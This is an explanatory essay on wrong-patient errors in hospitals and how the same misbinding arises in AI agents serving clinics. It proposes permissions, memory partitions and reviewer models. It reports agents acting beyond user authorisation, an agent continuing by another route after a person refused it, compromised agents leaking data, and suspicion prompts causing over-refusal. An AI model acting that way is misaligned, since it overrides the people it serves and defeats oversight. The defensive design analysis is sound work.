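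The Bronx team also had trouble with the software. In testing, some orders went through without the check, and doctors who failed it could not place orders for that patient for the rest of the visit. When the check went live, it came on across the whole hospital by mistake, and the team had to remove and rebuild it. The delay from the check fell with practice, from 6.2 seconds to 4.0.

### An alert that asks about the diagnosis

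Suppose a doctor means to prescribe a blood-pressure drug for Ana but has Anna's chart open. Anna's list of conditions does not include high blood pressure, so the software prompts the doctor to enter what the drug is for. The doctor looks at the chart again and sees that it is Anna's. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports a test of such alerts in New York and Chicago.

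The study counted two kinds of correction, the usual retract-and-reorder event and the *abandon-and-reorder* event, in which a clinician starts an order, leaves it unsigned and soon places it for another patient. After the alerts were introduced, abandon-and-reorder events rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders, while retract-and-reorder events did not change significantly.

Lambert had predicted more abandonments, because an abandoned order can be an error that the clinician caught before signing. But if the alerts had only helped clinicians catch the same errors a few minutes earlier, retractions should have fallen. Clinicians may have caught errors they would otherwise have missed. Alternatively, some may have abandoned a legitimate order because of the alert and then happened to order the same drug for their next patient, which looks identical in the log. The study compared periods before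 and after the change, without randomisation, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the New York hospitals during the study. The rise in abandonments is therefore promising, but it does not establish that fewer errors reached patients.

These alerts also have an obvious blind spot. If Anna has high blood pressure as well, nothing appears.

### The revised guidance

To update the US safety guide on patient identification, Weatherford and colleagues found 896 papers published since 2017 and kept 148. Of the revised guide's 14 recommendations, seven are graded as strong, six as medium and one as required by law or regulation. Hospitals in a Medicare and Medicaid payment programme have to assess themselves against the guides every year.

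Re-entry is not one of the 14, although Columbia University credits Adelman's trial for the guide's advice to enter a patient's initials before signing. Several of the strong recommendations concern what the software displays, such as identifying details on every screen and names that look different on adjacent lines. The additions include electronic identification, such as barcodes on wristbands, and *biometrics*, which means recognising a person by their fingerprint, face or palm veins.

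The guide gives biometrics only a medium rating. Privacy laws also restrict them in some places, and facial recognition may be less accurate for Black patients. But a palm scan requires the patient's palm, so staff cannot complete the check by reading from a chart.

### Why the source of the identifiers matters

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a wrong record has a 1 in 500 chance of matching the intended patient's name and a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching the date of birth. If the two matches are independent, the chance that a wrong record passes both checks is

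1/500 × 1/20,000 = 1/10,000,000.

If the person checking reads both identifiers from the wrong record and compares them with that same record, they will always match, so the chance of passing is 1. Checking a third or fourth identifier from that record would not help catch the error.

Most real checks fall somewhere in between. If staff copy the identifiers from the open record in a share *q* of checks, then

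P(pass | wrong record) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 1/10,000,000.

If *q* is 1%, about 1 in 100 wrong records gets through, 100,000 times as many as in the first calculation. Once two good identifiers are in use, reducing *q* prevents far more errors than adding a third identifier.

The two facts may also depend on each other, or on how somebody found the record. Twins share a surname and usually a birthday. A record found by searching for a name will match that name, so only the date of birth can reveal that it is the wrong record, and the chance of a wrong record passing rises to 1 in 20,000. In the Massachusetts kidney case, the surgeon had searched by name, so checking the name again could not have exposed the mistake.

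A source is independent here if it would still identify the right person when the record is wrong. Ana's own answer at the bedside is independent, and so is a doctor's memory of whom they are treating.

### Four ways for an agent to confirm

Suppose the clinic's assistant has opened Anna's record by mistake and is about to renew a prescription in it. In one case, Ana has logged in and requested the renewal herself. In the other, a nurse has requested it for "Ms Ruiz", meaning Ana.

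| Check | Ana asked | A nurse asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model restates the patient's name and date of birth from its context | May catch the error if the context also names Ana | Passes |
| A second model reads the same context | May catch the error if the context also names Ana | Passes |
| Software compares the record with the authenticated session | Blocks the order | Passes, because the session identifies only the nurse |
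| Software asks the user for the patient's date of birth and compares it with the record | Blocks the order | Blocks the order |

**Restating the name.** An agent can be instructed to state two identifiers before each order, as in the hospital rule, but it takes both from its context. If the context contains only Anna's record, *q* is 1. The instruction might help when the context also contains the right details and the model has copied the wrong ones, though a program that compares record numbers would catch that error more reliably.

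Telling an agent to be suspicious can also make it refuse too much. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents operating a phone respond to pop-ups that request permissions. One instruction had the agent ask itself whether the task needed the permission. This reduced excessive grants by the more permissive models, but GPT and Doubao also granted fewer of the permissions they needed. A longer, four-step version almost eliminated excessive grants, but it also led agents to refuse many more legitimate requests. An instruction like this changes how willing the agent is to act without giving it any new facts.

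A second model that reviews the same text lacks the same information as the first, so, like Ghafouri's judges, it cannot find a mismatch that the text does not contain.

A reviewer's performance can still depend on what it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or tool results. When Anthropic included those, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. One likely reason is that the agent's explanations could bias it towards approval.

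One of Anthropic's examples is very close to misbinding. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer blocks such actions because the job might belong to somebody else. It can do this without identifying the job's owner, because it only has to check whether the user named that job.

On 52 real overreaching actions, however, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. It also cannot check where a job number came from, because it does not see search results. Ghafouri's judges did much better when they could read the record system's responses. This is probably because authorisation depends mostly on what the user wrote, while checking whether a record belongs to Ana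 requires the record. To check identity, the reviewer should get the user's words, the action, and the subject's details, with those details taken directly from the database.

Ana's authenticated session is an independent source, because the software verified her login before the model read anything. If she may change only record 20416, an order for 20417 is wrong however convincing the agent's reasons are. This check fails if the stored link between login and record is wrong, just as owner names failed in AppWorld when somebody wrote down the wrong owner. A nurse may order for either patient, so a nurse's session can't establish which one the nurse meant.

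Only the nurse knows which Ms Ruiz they meant, so the nurse has to supply the identifying detail. The prompt "Renew the tablets for Anna Ruiz, born 1962?" already contains that detail, and the nurse only has to click. Asking for the patient's date of birth works like re-entry, provided that Anna's isn't on the screen to copy. The software itself should compare the reply with the database, so that the model can't explain away a mismatch.

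### What people notice in approval prompts

Most agents that ask for confirmation require only a click. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully people check before they click. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

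Testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of prompts. Most prompts are harmless, so that rate alone proves little, but together with the testers' low refusal rates it suggests that many people have stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People may take more care with their own files, although other evidence is not encouraging. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often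 approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task required. People who had to approve every action approved 40.3% of these unnecessary ones. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions.

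Some of that gap is a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. But the group's overall blocking rate was also about 20 percentage points lower. Yan recruited some of the group's members after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. People in all the groups felt equally in control.

When prompted to confirm every action, 88% of Yan's participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. People seem to stop an action when they recognise that its consequence is unwelcome. An order for the wrong person has no such warning sign. Renewing blood-pressure tablets for Anna Ruiz looks like the routine job the nurse asked for, apart from one extra letter in the name.

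Interrupting people makes them somewhat more likely to notice that an agent is misbehaving. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent, for example, leaked private information from an unrelated task. Participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases after a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that stopped their work only when the output was suspicious. Honest mistakes might be easier to spot, since these attacks were designed to deceive.

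None of these experiments planted a request that named the wrong person, so we don't know how often people would catch one. The hospital studies give some reason to hope that the rate would be higher. Green's check kept most of its effect for two years, whereas Anthropic's testers lost most of their effectiveness within a session. A doctor knows whom they are treating and can answer the question at once, but a tester has to work out what an unfamiliar command does. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those plan rejections are surely changes of mind, but they show that people read the plans.

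### Asking less often, and for a fact

Repeated prompts can lead people to turn confirmation off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only constant approval prompts or an automatic reviewer that users have little control over.

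In the clinic described earlier, 12 of the day's 400 requests fit two records, and guessing would put about six in the wrong chart. If the assistant asked staff to click to confirm all 400, and they caught errors at the 5% rate of Anthropic's tired testers, they would stop about one error every three days. This is only a rough estimate, because the 5% rate comes from a different kind of error. Asking for a date of birth in only the 12 doubtful cases would take about 80 seconds of typing a day, plus the wait for replies. The assistant should also ask before actions that could do serious harm, because a search that finds only Anna raises no doubt, even if she is the wrong person.

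The remaining prompts should be easy to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 cases in the file-damage reports. A nurse who sees "add prescription, patient 20417" has no reason to object. The prompt should give the drug and the patient's full name and date of birth. The software should take these from the database, because the model may describe a different patient from the one whose record it will change. This is still only a one-click check, and that kind of check prevented 16% of errors in Adelman's trial.

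Refusing a request also has to stop the agent from carrying it out. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. If a nurse rejects an order for Anna, the software should block that order in every tool the agent has. Blocking Anna's whole record would repeat the fault in the Bronx, where a failed check kept doctors from ordering anything for the patient.

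## Matching person to action by machine: barcodes, partitions and session-bound permissions

Hospitals scan barcodes at the bedside to match patients with their drugs, and the software around an agent can match users with records in much the same way. Unlike a confirmation box, which a nurse can click through without reading, these checks don't depend on anyone's attention. They can still pass the wrong person if the code or the login belongs to someone else.

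### Scanning the wristband and the drug

Suppose Ana and Anna Ruiz are both in hospital. When Ana's tablets are due, a nurse scans the record number on Ana's wristband, then the code on the packet, which identifies the drug and its strength. The software looks up the orders in that record and warns the nurse if none of them matches the packet.

Poon and colleagues studied such a system in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010). Observers at an academic medical centre watched nurses give 14,041 doses, some on units that had the system and some on units that did not yet. The researchers also reviewed 3,082 orders that staff had copied into the drug record.

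| | Without barcodes | With barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0% |

Errors in giving drugs fell by 41%, but that figure covers wrong drugs and wrong doses as well as wrong patients. The study was not randomised, and the hospital introduced scanning and an electronic drug record at the same time. The electronic record probably explains why copying errors stopped, and it may have prevented some of the other errors.

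Bedside scanning of drugs nevertheless spread quickly, from 1.5% of US hospitals in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*. It doesn't seem to take much extra time. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital. Drug rounds took about as long on the ward with scanning as on the ward without it. Nurses checked patients' identity 74% of the time without scanning and more often with it.

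### When the code is not on the patient

A patient's wristband may be too crumpled to scan, or it may be under the blanket while the patient sleeps, so nurses find another way to give the drug. In a 2008 study, which *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* summarises, Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Some staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes to the computer cart. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them together on their rounds.

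Both practices pass the software's check, because it compares a code with a database, not with the patient. The table shows what the software would do in four cases where Anna is about to get Ana's tablets.

| What went wrong | Result of the scan |
|---|---|
| The nurse goes to Anna's bed by mistake and scans her wristband | Warning, unless Anna has an order for the same drug |
| The nurse scans a copy of Ana's barcode on the cart, then goes to Anna's bed | No warning |
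| Admissions staff put Ana's wristband on Anna | No warning |
| A doctor entered Ana's order in Anna's record | No warning |

In the second and third cases, the code no longer matches the person. In the last case it does, but the order is in the wrong record, so scanning only ensures that the nurse carries out the mistake. Barcodes therefore help prevent nurses from giving a drug to the wrong patient, but they do little about the wrong-patient orders that the retract-and-reorder query counts.

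Punishing nurses for workarounds won't necessarily stop them. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, based on covert observation in four Dutch hospitals, describes workarounds as nurses' way of coping with shortcomings in the technology. A hospital that wants nurses to scan the barcodes on patients' wrists needs wristbands that scan reliably.

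### The same check for an agent

An agent has no wristband to scan, but its users log in. The clinic's software could use that login as follows when Ana asks to renew her blood-pressure tablets:

1. Ana logs in, and the software verifies her identity. This creates an authenticated session.
2. The software issues a permission that names Ana as the requester, record 20416 as the subject, the actions she may take and an expiry time 15 minutes away. A digital signature prevents anyone from altering it.
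3. The model searches its notes. The software adds Ana's identity to the search, so only her partition and any material meant for everyone can come back.
4. The model proposes an action, such as renewing a prescription in record 20417, which is Anna's.
5. The order tool compares the proposed record with the one in the permission. They differ, so it refuses and logs the attempt.

If *A* is the set of actions in the permission, *s* is its subject and *e* is its expiry time, the tool carries out action *a* on record *x* at time *t* only if

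*a* ∈ *A*, owner(*x*) = *s* and *t* < *e*.

The model can choose *a* and *x*, but it can't change *A*, *s* or *e*. The permission works like one of Hardy's capabilities, because the authority comes with the request instead of belonging to the agent.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose a general version of this design. The model picks an action from a fixed list and fills in its details. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then decides whether to allow the action, based on facts such as the user's identity and the session. If the program allows it, a third component makes the call, so the model never contacts the order system directly.

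Cloud providers now recommend something similar for memory. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises developers to partition an agent's memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group, depending on which boundaries matter for the work. Each partition has a path, such as one for a support agent's notes on a given user's preferences, and the service fills in the user's identifier when the agent makes a call. A separate access policy lists the paths the agent's role may open. According to AWS, this policy will deny access to a path the agent has built incorrectly.

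That second layer has a gap when one agent serves everybody. The policy is attached to the agent's role, and the clinic's assistant needs a role that can open every patient's partition. If a fault puts Anna's identifier in the path instead of Ana's, the role can still open it. To close the gap, the clinic has to issue each session credentials that cover only that user's partition.

### Where the user's name comes from

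Some researchers put the check even deeper, in a layer that corresponds to an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can access. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) draw the same comparison in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and note that later text can override security rules given to the model only as text.

Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, built such a layer for several agents that serve the same user. Each note records the user it concerns, the agent that wrote it and whether other agents may see it. The kernel runs the search for the current user and then applies one rule:

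agent *i* can see note *m* only if *i* wrote *m* or *m* is marked as shared.

If the mark is missing or garbled, the kernel treats the note as private. In 450 trials with shared notes, none of the 1,798 items the agents retrieved was of the type the system keeps private by default. Lum and Zhang also report no exposure in 450 trials with only private notes, but those trials used a comparison system without the kernel's management, so they provide little evidence of how well the kernel enforces the rule.

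The rule also assumes that the kernel has identified the user correctly. The kernel first looks for an identifier attached to the request. If there isn't one, it falls back on the most recently registered session, then on a list of previous users, and finally on the agent's own identifier. Lum and Zhang introduced this order because using the agent's identifier alone had mixed up users when trials ran at the same time. They acknowledge that if the kernel picks the wrong user, it will protect the wrong partition.

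A clinic should remove most of that list. If Anna logged in a minute ago and Ana's request arrives without an identifier, the most recent session is Anna's, and the kernel will open Anna's notes for Ana. A barcode stuck to the cart fails in the same way, because the code is genuine and the check runs, but nobody has connected the code to the person being served. A request without a verified identity should fail, and the user should have to log in again.

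### Acting for somebody else

At a clinic, parents book for children, secretaries manage doctors' calendars, and nurses order tests for patients. The software needs a separate record of each permission, stating who may act, for whom, what they may do and until when.

| Who acts | Whose record or account | Source of the authority | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's daughter | Ana's record | Ana's consent | On a set date, or when Ana withdraws it |
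| A father | His child's record | Legal responsibility for the child | At the age the law sets |
| A secretary | A doctor's calendar | The doctor's instruction | When either of them changes jobs |
| A nurse | Records of patients in their care | Their role at the clinic | When the care ends |

If *G* is the set of permissions in force at the time of the request, the software allows requester *r* to take action *a* for subject *s* only if

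*r* = *s* and *a* is open to patients, or (*r*, *s*, *a*) ∈ *G*.

Ana's daughter should log in as herself. If she uses Ana's password, the log will show Ana as the requester, and the clinic can't let her book appointments without also letting her read test results. OAuth, a standard many online services use to give programs limited access to an account, has an extension that lets a permission name both the person it concerns and the party acting for them.

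Two experiments show why it is unsafe to let the agent remember who may do what, though this may seem simpler. For example, Ana could tell the assistant that her daughter helps with appointments, and the assistant could save a note.

Agents can lose the limits on a proposal when they store it in memory. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents kept in long-term memory after a series of conversations. One of them, OpenJarvis, preserved restrictions on where a proposal applied in only 4 to 11% of the restricted proposals it stored. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86 to 100% appeared in memory as confirmed. An instruction such as "My daughter may book appointments, but don't show her my results" could easily be stored as "daughter manages Ana's care".

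The second concerns withdrawal. *Manufactured Confidence* describes a test in which someone mentions early in a conversation that Alice is an administrator. When someone said later in the same conversation that she had lost the role, two commercial memory products updated their notes, and the agent granted none of 16 requests that required the role. When the change happened in a session the agent never saw, both products kept the old note, and the agent granted 69% of requests with one and 75% with the other. Nothing in the note showed its age. If Ana withdraws her consent at the front desk, nothing in the assistant's memory shows that the consent has ended, whereas a withdrawal entered in a permission record that the desk and the assistant share takes effect at once.

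The nurse is the hardest entry in the table, because the nurse may open both Ruiz charts. With a standing permission for a clinic of 2,000 patients, the agent could put each order the nurse requests into any of 1,999 wrong records without breaking a rule. The clinic can narrow this by issuing a permission for each task. The nurse identifies the patient at the start, for example by entering a date of birth, and the software grants access to only that patient's record until the task is finished. If the agent then switches to Anna's record after an interruption or copies the wrong number, the tool rejects the request.

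The later checks then depend on the nurse selecting the right patient at the start, much as checks on a ward depend on the patient wearing the right wristband. A nurse who selects Anna while thinking of Ana gets a permission for Anna, and every later check will pass. This is still an improvement, because the mistake can now happen at only one moment, and the clinic can put its best confirmation step there.

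### A check on every path

The rule takes one line, but a memory system has many ways to reach a record, and each of them has to apply it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them had built, and found a path that didn't apply the rule. MemClaw divides notes by customer organisation, then by team of agents, then by single agent. If it hosted the Ruiz clinic, the clinic would be one organisation, and its booking agents and prescribing agents might be two teams.

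An agent can find a note in MemClaw by searching for its content or by giving its number. On 30 May 2026 the researchers gave an agent credentials that should have confined it to its own team, then had it request another team's note by number. MemClaw identified the agent correctly but still returned the note, because the code that fetched notes by number checked only whether the agent and the note belonged to the same organisation. The researchers had suspected that they got their first results only because the credential they used didn't identify an agent, and this test ruled that out.

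The service's operators fixed the code the next day. In a larger test, all 36 such requests from agents confined to their team failed. Another 36 from agents with wider permission succeeded, as did 12 within a team. The refusal now looks the same as the reply for a note that doesn't exist, so it doesn't reveal whether the note exists.

When searches used a credential for the whole organisation and a filter for one team, 72 of 164 still returned a note the searcher should not have had access to, and 4 of 28 failed to return one the searcher was entitled to. In a separate test in the same study, 80 searches by other teams' agents produced no leaks, so the leak rate evidently depends on the set-up. Margalit and colleagues were evaluating their own product, but they published its faults and their logs.

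Other products have had similar gaps. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a system called AgentMemory failed a test of keeping users' data separate. According to a later bug report, one of AgentMemory's search paths did not filter by agent.

The safest fix is to make the owner part of the lookup. The software asks the database for a note whose number is 831 and whose owner is Ana, rather than fetching note 831 and then deciding whether to show it. If no note meets both conditions, the database returns nothing. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, does this for every action in its review screen that changes a note. But everyone who uses the screen shares one login, so the check separates the agents' records but can't keep one reviewer away from another's notes.

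### Facts that lose their owner

A filter can also run on every path and still fail, if the record has no owner or the wrong one. Deng found this fault in Engram, the open-source memory system he had built for his search experiments. In the clinic it would have worked like this:

1. Ana tells the assistant that she is allergic to penicillin, and the software saves the conversation under her name.
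2. A model later condenses the conversation into a short fact, "allergic to penicillin".
3. The software saves the fact as a new record, but the condensing step doesn't know who is logged in, so the owner field stays empty.
4. Engram treats records without an owner as common property, so the fact now turns up in searches made for any patient.

The original conversation stayed private, but the fact condensed from it was exposed and was easier to find. Before anyone outside the project had used the system, Deng fixed the fault by adding one line that copies the owner from the conversation to the fact. In Lum and Zhang's kernel, a note with no sharing mark is private, so a similar omission would hide the fact instead of exposing it. Neither outcome is good for a clinic, but staff may notice a missing allergy when they ask the patient about it.

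Deng found this fault during an audit of steps that handled everyone's records together, and closed seven leaks, including this one. Three of them could make a patient's own information disappear from searches without showing it to anyone else.

Engram did not save a new note if it closely resembled one already in memory, and it compared new notes with those of all users. Suppose Ben Carter's penicillin allergy is on file when Ana reports hers. Engram would discard Ana's note as a duplicate. A search of her partition would then find no allergy, and the amoxicillin order would go ahead even though the partition was working correctly.

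Even if Engram had saved both notes, it could still have hidden Ana's in favor of Ben's. It later merged notes that were nearly the same and hid whichever one it rated less important, even if the two belonged to different people.

Filtering too late could also hide a searcher's own notes. Engram collected the best matches from all users' notes, then removed those the searcher couldn't see. If other people's notes filled the list, the searcher got nothing back, even if they had a matching note. Software therefore has to apply the owner filter before it ranks notes, as Microsoft's AIM does, and also before it merges them or removes duplicates. A test that checks only for other people's data in the results would have missed all three faults.

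### The case for fixed boundaries, and what they cost

Bhattarai and Vu argue that no amount of training can replace such checks, because rules, requests and documents all reach a model as one stream of text, and somebody could imitate any mark that separates them. They compare this to a problem with databases, which once ran commands that attackers typed into web forms. Developers solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels, rather than by training the database to detect suspicious input.

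They also guarantee that nothing the model writes can make a forbidden action happen if the program that decides is correct, contains no language model and examines every action. This is close to true by definition, so the guarantee depends mostly on whether those conditions hold. MemClaw's lookup by number, for example, did not check enough.

Their argument is mainly about attackers and arguably proves less about honest mistakes, such as the clinic's assistant confusing Ana with Anna. Comparing two record numbers still helps prevent these errors, takes almost no effort, and gives the same answer whichever model is running. A good enough model might make such mistakes so rarely that the extra machinery isn't worth building, but models differ a great deal in how they treat someone else's login, and an operator can't tell in advance how the next version will behave. Owner names in the text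 of a note are also useful as a second layer, since they help the model avoid calls that the tool would block.

Fixed boundaries don't prevent the large class of errors an agent can make while acting within its permissions. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish preventing forbidden actions from preventing all harm, and point out that someone who is allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one. Similarly, an agent with permission for Ana's record can still order the wrong drug in it, or rely on a note that carries the wrong patient's name.

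The first drawback of isolation is the loss of knowledge that users could have shared. Lum and Zhang's results suggest that this kind of loss can be large when the boundary is in the wrong place. With GPT-4o as the assistant, answers scored 4.69 out of 5 for using what other agents had learned about the user when agents shared notes, and 1.05 when each agent's notes were private. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as how they identified the user, so not all of the gap is due to isolation. Because all these notes concerned the same person, partitioning them by person instead of by agent would have kept the benefit. For example, Ana's booking agent and her prescribing agent should both know about her allergy.

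Knowledge that is useful to everyone can have its own partition. AWS accepts shared partitions, such as a common store of product information, as long as somebody has designed and authorised them. The clinic could keep its instructions for insurers' forms in one, after removing details about individual patients, and let only a few people write to it.

The second drawback is the extra work. Every note needs an owner and a subject, every tool has to check them, and somebody must keep the list of permissions up to date. Old notes are a particular problem because many won't identify the patient. Guessing would put some of them in the wrong partition, where the software would treat them as reliable. It is safer to leave them out of searches until someone has identified the patient.

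The third drawback is that the assistant will refuse some people who are entitled to access. If 2% of the clinic's 400 daily requests come from relatives whose permission nobody has recorded, it will turn away eight people a day at first. Most of them can fix this with one visit to the front desk, so the number should fall. Short-lived permissions can also expire during a long task, and the software should renew them only while the user's session is valid. In an emergency, a doctor should be able to open any chart at once by giving a reason. That access should end after a short time, and a colleague should review it the next day.

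Whether the boundaries last will depend largely on how the clinic handles refusals. If refusals are frequent and slow to resolve, staff will share logins, or an administrator will give the assistant one account that can open everything. Like the barcode on the cart, that account would let the checks pass without matching the person to the action. The number of refusals and emergency overrides each week is an early warning of these workarounds.

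The refusals are also worth reading one by one. When the order tool blocks an attempt to write in Anna's chart during Ana's session, the log records a wrong-person action that the agent hadn't noticed and that the retract-and-reorder query could never count. AWS recommends an alarm for attempts to read across partitions, mainly to detect attacks, but in a clinic most of these attempts may be ordinary misbinding.

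Before the system goes live, the clinic should test every operation on invented patients: fetching by number, searching, condensing, merging, deleting and exporting. Each test needs one request that should fail and one that should succeed, because otherwise a system that refuses every request would pass. The clinic should also store the same fact for two patients and check that both records still contain it a day later.
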